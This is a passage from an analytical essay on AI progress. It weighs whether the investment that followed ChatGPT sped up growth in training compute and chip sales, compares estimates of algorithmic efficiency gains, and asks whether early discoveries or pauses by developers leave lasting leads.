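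If total investment was closer to $50 billion, ChatGPT's $10 billion was a fifth of it. Christiano's conversion of roughly half a week for each extra percent of investment then gives eight to ten weeks, which is within Habryka's range. Much of their disagreement may have come from the estimate of total investment, which neither of them disputed.

Habryka's multiplier of three to five is plausible only for money that went almost entirely to the leading AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so a dollar spent only on them did three to five times as much for them as a dollar spread across all AI compute. A general increase in AI investment also pays for things like advertising systems and image generators.

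Christiano's point about timing also limits the effect. GPT-4 came out fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same rush of investment, ChatGPT brought the money forward by only fifteen weeks. Later milestones would move forward by that much only if chips, staff and ideas all arrived earlier along with the money. Habryka's estimate of sixteen weeks therefore depends on either momentum or a rush that would have come much later without ChatGPT.

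### Training compute before ChatGPT

OpenAI's "AI and Compute" (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. The 2012 run trained AlexNet, an image-recognition model, and the 2017 run trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. Better chips contributed, but the growth came mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. The hardware for the largest runs still cost only a few million dollars, so OpenAI thought the growth could continue for several more years.

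OpenAI later extended the record back to 1959. Until 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law, and the booms and winters in AI funding had little effect on that rate. This counts against a strong link between AI's success and its compute. But researchers before 2012 mostly used whatever computers they had, so training compute grew with the general progress of computing.

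Carey (2018) replied that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable, and by 2021 the growth seemed to have stopped. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* reported that the largest runs had grown by less than one doubling in three years. That finding probably depends on OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, which works out at about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, because GPT-3 used only about twice as many in 2020. But Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, which is about 1,400 times AlexNet's total, not the 300,000 times in OpenAI's figures. If the lower figure is right, growth seemed to stop mostly because OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero was too high.

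*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) found a steadier trend in a larger sample, 121 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. It estimated that the computing power used to train them doubled every 17 to 29 months before modern deep learning began around 2010, and every 4 to 9 months afterward. The central estimate for 2012 to 2022 is a doubling every 5.7 months, or slightly more than fourfold growth a year.

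In 2022 CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, warned that this growth could not last and that a slowdown "may have already begun". Training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and coordinating thousands of processors was difficult. But in April 2022 Google published PaLM, a language model trained with eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and the same year OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about eight times as much as PaLM. The obstacles were real, but companies were willing to spend far more to overcome them than CSET expected.

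### Did the largest training runs grow faster?

The table below shows how much training compute grew between some of the largest training runs of their time. GPT-4's figure comes from *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum analysis of compute growth, and the rest come from Epoch AI. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, are estimates by people outside the companies.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth per year since the row above |
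|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | – |
| GNMT (Google's translation model) | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 11× |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3× |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 4.5× |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 4× |

OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training run in 2022, so ChatGPT's success did not affect its budget. After GPT-4, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew at about the same rate as before. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* likewise gives a single growth rate for frontier language models (the most capable of their time) since 2020, which is fivefold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a rate of 4.1-fold a year for notable models of all kinds since 2010.

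Epoch AI estimates that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar's worth of AI chips has become about 1.5 times as powerful each year since 2023. Together, these account for the fivefold yearly growth in compute. By mid-2025, the record training run was 25 times as large as GPT-4's, but better chips would have made it only about 2.5 times as large if budgets had stayed at GPT-4's level.

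The money drawn in since ChatGPT kept the growth of training compute from slowing but didn't make it faster than before. That is still a large effect, because this growth has come to depend on AI's commercial success. In 2018, a company could spend a few million dollars on a training run without proving that anybody wanted the result. Grok 4's training run cost about $500 million, and few companies can keep raising budgets from that level without revenue or eager investors.

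The best models did not always come from the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. GPT-5 probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models.

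Epoch AI attributes this to a change in training methods. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text (pre-training) and then improve its behaviour with further training (post-training). Until 2024, post-training typically took about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training. New methods for teaching models to reason then made post-training far more useful. As a rough illustration, a company that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million, still spend $2 million on post-training, and get the same performance. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon, and applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long.

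In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. There may be larger ones that haven't been reported, because companies now publish little about their models. If there are none, the trend in the table has paused during the largest spending boom in AI's history, which would mean that the size of training runs depends only weakly on spending.

### A jump in chip sales

The money visibly sped up the growth of total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Nvidia's AI sales in dollars more than quadrupled in 2023 and then grew about 70% a year.

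If sales would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold in 2023, the surge left them 2.4 times as high as they would have been, almost one extra year of growth. Sales then kept growing from that higher level. The surge seems to have brought growth forward by about a year, a lead that has neither shrunk nor grown since.

However, nobody knows how much sales would have grown without ChatGPT. The best estimate of the normal growth rate is Epoch AI's, which is that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, but that period includes the surge. Nvidia's H100 chip, which had been in development for years, also went on sale around the time of ChatGPT's release and would have raised the computing power sold in 2023 even without ChatGPT. If Christiano was right about GPT-4, most of the surge would have happened anyway, a few months later.

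The growth rate may have fallen again since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant. Buyers may just be waiting for Rubin, the next generation of Nvidia chips, which had not appeared in Nvidia's reported sales by July 2026. Other suppliers were growing quickly. Shipments of Google's own AI chips, measured by computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

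### More chips for experiments and customers

OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that, allowing for better chips, OpenAI's compute quadrupled each year, faster than the world's total grew. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs for released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and basic research.

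Developers also need chips for inference, which means running finished models for customers. Inference already used more compute than training in 2018. It has grown quickly since AI agents became popular, because an agent may work for hours on a single request. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power, because newer chips also have better memory and exchange data faster.

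Chips that serve customers don't train models, but they bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Companies can also switch them to training if they want a much larger run, as OpenAI pointed out in 2018. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that training runs would start growing again for a similar reason, because the supply of chips had kept growing while the runs had not.

### Spending in 2026 and after

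Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI, which mostly rents its chips, expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

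The large cloud companies once paid for their data centres easily out of their earnings. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of five of them, the four above and Oracle, would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. If it grew 70% a year and the world economy stayed the same size, it would reach about 3% of output after two more years and 14% after five. Spending on that scale would be possible only if AI had begun to make the economy grow much faster.

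The computing power sold in AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year, because spending has risen about 1.7-fold a year and performance per dollar about 1.5-fold. If spending levelled off, growth in the total stock of computing power would eventually slow to 1.5-fold a year. The slowdown would be gradual because the stock tripled in 2025, which means that one year's sales made up two thirds of it. If spending stayed flat, chips kept improving at the same rate and none were retired, the stock would double in the next year, grow by about 75% the year after, and then grow more slowly.

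Companies still plan to grow rapidly through 2027. OpenAI has forecast internally that its data centres will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts that year. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025 to 2027, a little slower than before. Meta expects that by January 2028 its Hyperion site will have more than twice the computing capacity of today's largest data centre.

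### Memory, power and chip factories

The chip industry could respond quickly in 2023 because AI used so little of its capacity. Second Thoughts points out that manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch factories from other products to AI chips. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* estimated in 2025 that AI still took only 5% to 10% of TSMC's most advanced production.

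That spare capacity is running out. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's production of DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. The shortage has already raised the prices of laptops and phones. The rent for H100 chips, which had been falling as they aged, began to rise steeply in 2026 because customers wanted every available chip, even older ones. By 2030 AI may be using most of the world's advanced chip production, and then its compute can grow only as fast as that production does.

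Projects also take longer as they grow. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Edelman and Ho (2025) estimated the time from planning a project to using the result (the lead time) at different levels of spending.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
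| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Expand an existing chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the length of a project. Longer projects slow investment because investors prefer to proceed in stages. They pay for ten times as much compute, then wait to see how much the resulting AI earns before deciding on the next tenfold increase. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, its compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. With the longer waits, Edelman and Ho expected it to reach that level around 2035.

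Lead times also mean that growth over the next few years depends largely on decisions companies have already made. The data centres that opened in 2026 mostly reflect what investors believed in 2024. A major success or failure today will therefore affect the supply of compute mainly from 2028 onwards.

Companies can shorten some of these delays. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, whereas a project of that size normally takes one to two years. Edelman and Ho still expected a slowdown, though they accepted that governments could speed up construction and that companies could apply for permits before raising the money. They also suggested that better tests of AI's economic value might let investors decide without waiting for a finished product.

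### Forecasts of slower growth

*Slowdown After 2028* examines how the computing power used for training would grow once budgets stop rising. GPT-4 trained on about 24,000 chips in 2022, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones in 2026. Computing power would thus increase 160-fold, or about 3.55-fold a year. The Abilene system was expected to cost $22 billion to $28 billion. At the same pace, the system of 2028 would cost $140 billion, which the analysis calls barely plausible, and the system of 2030 would cost $770 billion. If funding stops growing before then, computing power would grow only as chips improve, by about 1.4-fold a year. Training compute would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

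Readers mostly accepted that growth would slow but disagreed about how much. One expected chip production to keep growing 1.3-fold a year and chips to improve 1.2-fold a year, so that computing power would grow 1.56-fold a year. Nvidia's high profit margins might shrink, making chips cheaper, but the post's author calculated that this would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another reader expected that if growth in computing power slowed sharply by 2029, the slowdown in AI progress would become obvious only in 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to make full use of the chips they have.

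There is also a limit to how long a training run can usefully last. Epoch AI finds that training runs for the largest models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that this accounts for roughly a third of the growth in training compute. But a run of more than about nine months wastes money, because the chips and methods available at its start are out of date by the end. Developers should reach that limit around 2027, after which they will need more chips to keep training compute growing at the old rate.

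In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord also expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His reasons concern how much progress additional compute can bring. Reinforcement learning, the method behind recent reasoning models, used so little compute at first that developers could increase it tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again. After that, each further step will be as expensive as it is for pre-training. The method also works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics. Ord expected the remaining room to scale reinforcement learning, along with a large delivery of new chips, to keep progress fairly fast in 2026.

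A participant in the thread answered with OpenAI's argument that better models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute and so for even better models. But the participant also objected that if a model learns to do tasks that take a person twice as long, it saves twice as much in wages, so the improvement pays for itself only if compute costs no more than double. The participant thought this reasoning too simple, and there is good reason to agree, because an agent that can finish a whole project may be worth far more than two agents that can each finish half.

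Chip production may also allow more growth than the forecasts of a slowdown suggest. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, a forum copy of a 2024 study by Epoch AI, gives a central estimate that by 2030 the world could make enough chips for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations. That is about 1,800 times the size of Grok 4's training run. The range was wide, from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. The estimate assumes that the chips would be paid for, so it doesn't contradict forecasts that the money will run short.

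### How strongly does compute respond to success?

Anthropic's growth gives a rough idea of how much one successful company raises its compute spending as its revenue grows. Its revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, while its compute spending has been rising about fourfold a year. In the first quarter of 2026 its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, and its compute spending then reportedly doubled, from about $3 billion to $6 billion a quarter. In both periods, each 1% increase in revenue went with an increase of about 0.6% in compute spending. That is a strong response, but cause runs both ways, since a company short of chips can't serve more customers.

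The world's supply of compute responds less than this. Anthropic got some of its new chips by agreeing in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 from a competitor, xAI, which had built it for its own use. Colossus 1 has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, but the deal added no chips to the world's total. Rents for AI chips also rose by about 30% in 2026, so part of the extra money went to higher prices rather than more compute.

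Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Their compute can therefore grow faster than the chip industry's output for a few years, as they take a larger share of it. After that, quadrupling their compute every year would require the world to more than double its spending on AI every year. This matches Christiano's example of companies that buy up all the available chips, except that the leading developers are doing it over several years.

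In the toy model with two inputs, c stands for how strongly compute responds to better software. The record since ChatGPT rules out a c of zero, but it also suggests that c has changed. In 2023 manufacturers could meet a surge in demand within months by switching factories to AI chips. A similar surge now would face shortages of memory, power and factory space. If a company responded by building a new chip factory, the first chips would arrive around 2030 or 2031.

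## Do better algorithms make the next ones come sooner?

A better algorithm doesn't need a new factory, so software could keep a lead while chips catch up, or extend it by helping researchers find more improvements. If better algorithms had been helping researchers in this way, we would expect algorithms to have improved faster and faster, or at least to have kept improving without needing more and more researchers and chips. We would also expect major discoveries to have led to a series of others.

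### Measuring progress in algorithms

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by choosing a score that an old model reached and finding how much compute newer methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. They trained later models until each one matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test pictures.

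EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures than AlexNet, and each pass took half as much arithmetic. It therefore used 22 × 2 = 44 times less compute. Over seven years, the average yearly saving is

44^(1/7) ≈ 1.7

The compute needed halved about every 16 months. Moore's law made computing about 11 times cheaper over the same period.

GoogLeNet had already cut the compute needed 4.3-fold by 2014. The requirement therefore halved about once a year until 2014, and about every year and a half from then until 2019. There are too few models to establish a slowdown, but they show no sign of acceleration, even though private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. Hernandez and Brown thought this growth in investment was probably important for keeping up the pace.

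The result depends on details of the comparison. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* adds that the choice of performance target matters. Old methods can reach a low target with a little more compute, so better algorithms look unimportant. But they might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a high target, in which case algorithms seem to explain almost all of the progress.

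### Why estimates run from 3-fold to 60-fold a year

For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a known relationship between a model's size and its errors in predicting text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that each year's better methods have the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed amounts. On this basis, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 each year.

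The estimate assumes a constant rate, so it can't show whether progress sped up. It also assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting this could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single scale of capability for 179 models. They assumed that capability C rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

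C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute provides, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimated value of k was 0.168, and b rose by an estimated 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the value of k comes from only twelve models in three of Meta's Llama families. Using one family alone gives a 4-fold fall each year, and using another gives a 20-fold fall.

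*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest estimates. Scher took several scores on an index of ten tests and tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach each one. That compute fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold, though the rates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the compute, a rate of roughly 40-fold a year.

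Scher measured catch-up, meaning how little compute someone needs to match a capability that already exists. This is easier than reaching it first, partly because a new model can learn from a stronger one's answers, a method called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT for 3% of its training compute. Scher also included improvements made after pre-training, which the 2024 study left out. In the comments on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a forum copy of the essay, a critic objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned for the tests and to use extra compute when answering. The critic still expected the minimum compute needed to match one of DeepSeek's models to fall about 13-fold in the following year.

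Patel and Han (2026) found a much lower figure experimentally in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models from scratch, combining the best-known public training recipe of each year from 2019 to 2025 with a public collection of text from each year. Together, the newer recipes and texts reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.57 a year. Better text accounted for more of the reduction than better recipes did.

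| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (range 1.8 to 6.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models on many tests | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach a score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small models on fairly easy tests, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
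| Epoch AI | Best guess for all stages of training | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) |

Summaries of the research also differ. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), on governments' ability to restrain AI, gives 3- to 60-fold.

### Has the rate risen?

The 2.7-fold rate for 2012 to 2023 and Scher's much higher rate for 2023 to 2025 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that progress has sped up. A fair test would apply one method to two periods. Scher did recalculate the rate using only models released since July 2024, and the median was almost exactly the same, although most of the original data also came from those months.

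The 2025 study did find that overall AI capabilities began to improve almost twice as fast around April 2024. But overall capability also depends on training compute and on how long models reason before they answer, so this isn't evidence that algorithms improved faster. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, sees signs that new methods have started to contribute more than they did from 2022 to 2024, when progress came largely from bigger models and more data, but none of the estimates can confirm this shift.

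Meanwhile, more people are looking for better methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that research and engineering staff across the sector has grown about 23% a year, and cites an estimate that AI companies' total headcount has grown about 140% a year since ChatGPT. If each good idea made the next one easier to find, a growing workforce should have sped up progress noticeably. Either ideas are getting harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips, or the extra researchers lack the compute to test their ideas.

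Discoveries also became less frequent across computer science. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced more than a hundred families of algorithms. In the 1970s, researchers discovered 23 new families and improved 34% of those already known. Both figures fell in later decades, perhaps because researchers had already found the easy improvements or because some algorithms couldn't be improved further. This is evidence against the claim that discoveries keep speeding each other up, though ideas becoming harder to find doesn't cause clawback by itself.

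### Gains that grow with computing power

In the toy model with two inputs, b stands for how strongly software progress depends on compute. The most detailed evidence about b comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work had implied that language models needed 22,000 times less training compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible for this reduction.

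They began with a small transformer, the type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that almost all of today's language models use. They replaced modern parts of the model and its training, such as the way it keeps track of word order and the method for adjusting it during training, with older versions. Most of the modern improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, including the switch to the transformer from an older type of network called an LSTM, they reduced compute only 7.9-fold. Published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, brought the total to less than 100-fold.

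Multiplying the separate savings would have given a 21.7-fold saving. Counted in doublings, overlap between the improvements removed about a third of the expected gain. Patel and Han's results show a similar pattern. Better text gave a 12-fold saving and better recipes 3.7-fold, which multiply to 44-fold, but their combined yearly rate compounds to only 15-fold over six years. An early idea can therefore deliver part of the gain that a later one would have brought.

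Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. They estimate that it was about 77-fold at the scale of notable models in 2017.

A second improvement also mattered more at larger scales. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that the rule put too little of the compute into more text, and demonstrated a better balance with a model called Chinchilla. The correction makes little difference to small models but saves a lot of compute on large ones.

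| Improvement | Saving at 2023 scale | Share of the explained gain, in doublings | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% | Yes |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% | Yes |
| All other improvements they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% | No |

Together, these save a factor of about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Improvements that work equally well at every scale amount to only about 9% a year. If these figures are right, most of the progress people attributed to a steady stream of new ideas came from applying more compute to two of them.

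The choice of baseline can even determine whether there appears to be any progress. If a company trains ever larger models with the same modern methods, their efficiency doesn't improve relative to a standard transformer. But it appears to improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with model size.

The study's weak point is that it extrapolates from small experiments. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, while the conclusions concern models trained with about 100,000 times as many. An earlier version of the study put the total saving at 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they spent on transformers.

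Other evidence is mixed. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs also grows with scale in speech recognition, but several other studies found little difference in how various designs scale. In the 2024 study, the versions of Ho and colleagues' equation that let the benefit of scale change fitted the data about as well as the version with a constant yearly improvement. The historical record alone therefore can't settle the question.

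### What would an early discovery have been worth?

If large gains depend on scale, an idea found early has less effect until there is enough compute to use it fully. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of training compute, and progress resumes only when more chips are available.

A rough calculation shows how this might have worked for the transformer. Suppose researchers had invented it in 2014 instead of 2017. Its compute advantage would have been smaller at first because training runs were smaller. If that advantage grew by 63% a year, it would have been about 18-fold in 2014 and 77-fold by 2017. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, so these savings equal about two and three years of growth, respectively.

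But the rest of the field would then have invented the transformer as well, so the lasting lead would have come only from whatever people had built on it in the meantime. In reality, the smaller improvements in the table gave at most a 2.6-fold saving in the six years after 2017. Three years' worth would be about 1.6-fold, or about four months of progress. Including the better balance between model size and text would raise the six-year saving to about 9.6-fold and three years' worth to about 3.1-fold, or about ten months of progress. The two-year lead would have shrunk to between four and ten months, a retained share of about 0.17 to 0.42. This estimate leaves out any extra money, chips or data that an early transformer might have attracted, which could have preserved more of the lead.

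If nobody else would have invented the transformer, the gain from it would have kept growing as compute increased. Dependence on scale therefore causes clawback only for ideas that other people would have found later.

Compute also helps researchers recognise good ideas. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many innovations work well in small models but not in large ones, so a company may need large experiments to choose between them. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea that looks useless in a small model could also turn out to be valuable in a large one. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the clever ideas in AI wouldn't have appeared if computing had not become cheaper, because researchers find them by trial and error. That would support Stein-Perlman's point that buying chips early can bring software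 progress forward.

Better data may be an exception. Epoch AI notes that AI has recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. If developers can keep improving their data without larger training runs, software progress depends less on compute than the history of the transformer suggests. But Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones have enough capacity to learn from lower-quality text too. An early improvement in data would then help immediately but matter less as models grew, which is another way clawback could happen.

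### Does it matter who finds an idea first?

The dispute over chain-of-thought prompting is partly about discovery and partly about how ideas spread. In *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, Conjecture says that once the technique was widely known, AI developers began training models to write out their reasoning, which made the models much more capable. On this view, models would have improved sooner if the technique had spread earlier. Rohin Shah asked why Conjecture thought the delay in its spread had slowed progress so drastically.

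The independent discoveries that Christiano cites are good evidence that no single person was essential. But they don't answer Conjecture's complaint, because the technique still took years to become popular afterwards. The importance of that delay depends on how much good the technique would have done in the meantime, and Christiano thinks the answer is little.

Later experience mostly supports him. Epoch AI thinks that training a model to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time at the scale of GPT-2, even though people could have had the idea then. Millidge explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, works only if the model sometimes gives a good answer on its own. Language models had to reach that point before the method could improve them much. If chain-of-thought prompting had become famous in 2020, developers might have tried training models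 this way sooner, but they would probably still have had to wait for better models to get most of the benefit.

The field may still have lost some time between when the technique became useful and when it became popular. Suppose this took a year, and the technique was worth a fivefold increase in compute. If larger training runs and better methods together were worth a 15-fold increase each year, AI was about seven months behind where it could have been. That gap closed when the technique spread, so only delays to later inventions that depended on it could have lasted.

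The mistaken rule for balancing model size and training text shows that independent discovery isn't always quick. The rule went uncorrected from 2020 to 2022, although the companies training large models had a strong financial reason to find the mistake. Ho and colleagues estimate that the corrected rule is 2 to 4 times as efficient at the scale of the largest models of their time. But the two rules are almost equally efficient at the scale of the original experiments, so the mistake became expensive, and easier to notice, only as training runs grew.

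Different ideas can also do the same job. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Srećković and others, which found that two methods of adjusting a transformer during training, stochastic gradient descent and the newer Adam, perform almost equally well with the right settings. Researchers had thought for years that the older method was much worse. If nobody had invented Adam, they might have got most of the same benefit by tuning stochastic gradient descent. Such substitutes make progress less dependent on any particular inventor, though a few examples can't show how often AI researchers make the same discovery independently.

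### After the transformer

The transformer, introduced in 2017, accounts for nearly three quarters of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues can explain. If major discoveries make the next ones come sooner, the years that followed should have been exceptionally productive. But when the same researchers replaced several of the later changes in a modern transformer with older versions, it scaled almost as well as before. In Patel and Han's experiments, the training recipes of 2019 to 2025 improved efficiency by only 1.24-fold a year. Epoch AI observes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, don't look very different as algorithms.

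These comparisons may undervalue what came later. Patel and Han argue that much of the research on model design aimed to make larger amounts of compute usable, for example by keeping long training runs from breaking down or allowing models to work with longer texts. A method called FlashAttention makes training faster without reducing the number of operations, so the usual measure doesn't count this gain. Small experiments can't show the full value of such work, because small models don't have the problems it solves.

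The transformer was followed mainly by larger training runs and by research that made them possible, but the largest runs grew only about threefold a year between 2016 and 2020, more slowly than in the previous four years. The measurements show little sign that the transformer sped up the search for better algorithms.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms comes in rare jumps, with long periods of small refinements between them. We can therefore learn little from easy ideas like chain-of-thought prompting about how soon someone else would have made the largest discoveries.

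## Do developers who fall behind or stop for a while catch up?

A company that stopped work for three months would soon catch up if AI progress kept to a timetable, but would stay three months behind if every step had to wait for the one before it. Stein-Perlman's AI Impacts post on overhangs has a simple model for each case. In the first, the developer returns to an underlying curve of progress, and in the second, it resumes at its old rate.

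Suppose a developer stops for three months, and a milestone was due a year after the pause began.

| After the pause | Milestone arrives | Pace after the pause | Share of the delay that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the curve | Month 12 | 33% faster than usual | 0 |
| Partial catch-up | Month 13.5 | 14% faster | 0.5 |
| Resume at the old rate | Month 15 | As usual | 1 |

To catch up, a developer has to progress faster than usual for a while, and this speedup is hard to detect after a short pause. A developer that stops for eleven days and makes up the time over the rest of the year has to work only about 3% faster.

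The two models also have different implications for whether a company can regain its lead after a pause. If a company that is three months ahead pauses for three months, its nearest rival catches up. The company then pulls ahead again under the first model, but loses its lead permanently under the second.

But one developer's recovery is weak evidence that the whole field would recover from a pause. A company that stops while its rivals continue can later read their papers, hire their staff, train its models on the outputs of their models, and buy the better chips that their orders helped fund. If every company stops, nobody does the work that would later help them catch up.

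### Late starters

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, more than seven years after OpenAI began. By July 2025 xAI had released Grok 4, the product of the largest known training run. The Chinese company DeepSeek also started in 2023, and it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. When R1 came out, it was 130 days behind the first proprietary model with an equally good score, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

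Both newcomers made up most of a seven-year gap in about two years because they didn't have to repeat the earlier work. Researchers had already published the design of the transformer and the rules for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text, and Nvidia sold chips to anyone who could pay. Matching an existing capability also takes much less compute than reaching it first, as Scher's figures showed.

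These cases suggest that a developer doesn't always have to take the steps at the same speed as the pioneers. They don't show that OpenAI could have skipped those steps in 2016, when nobody had taken them yet.

### A lag of a few months

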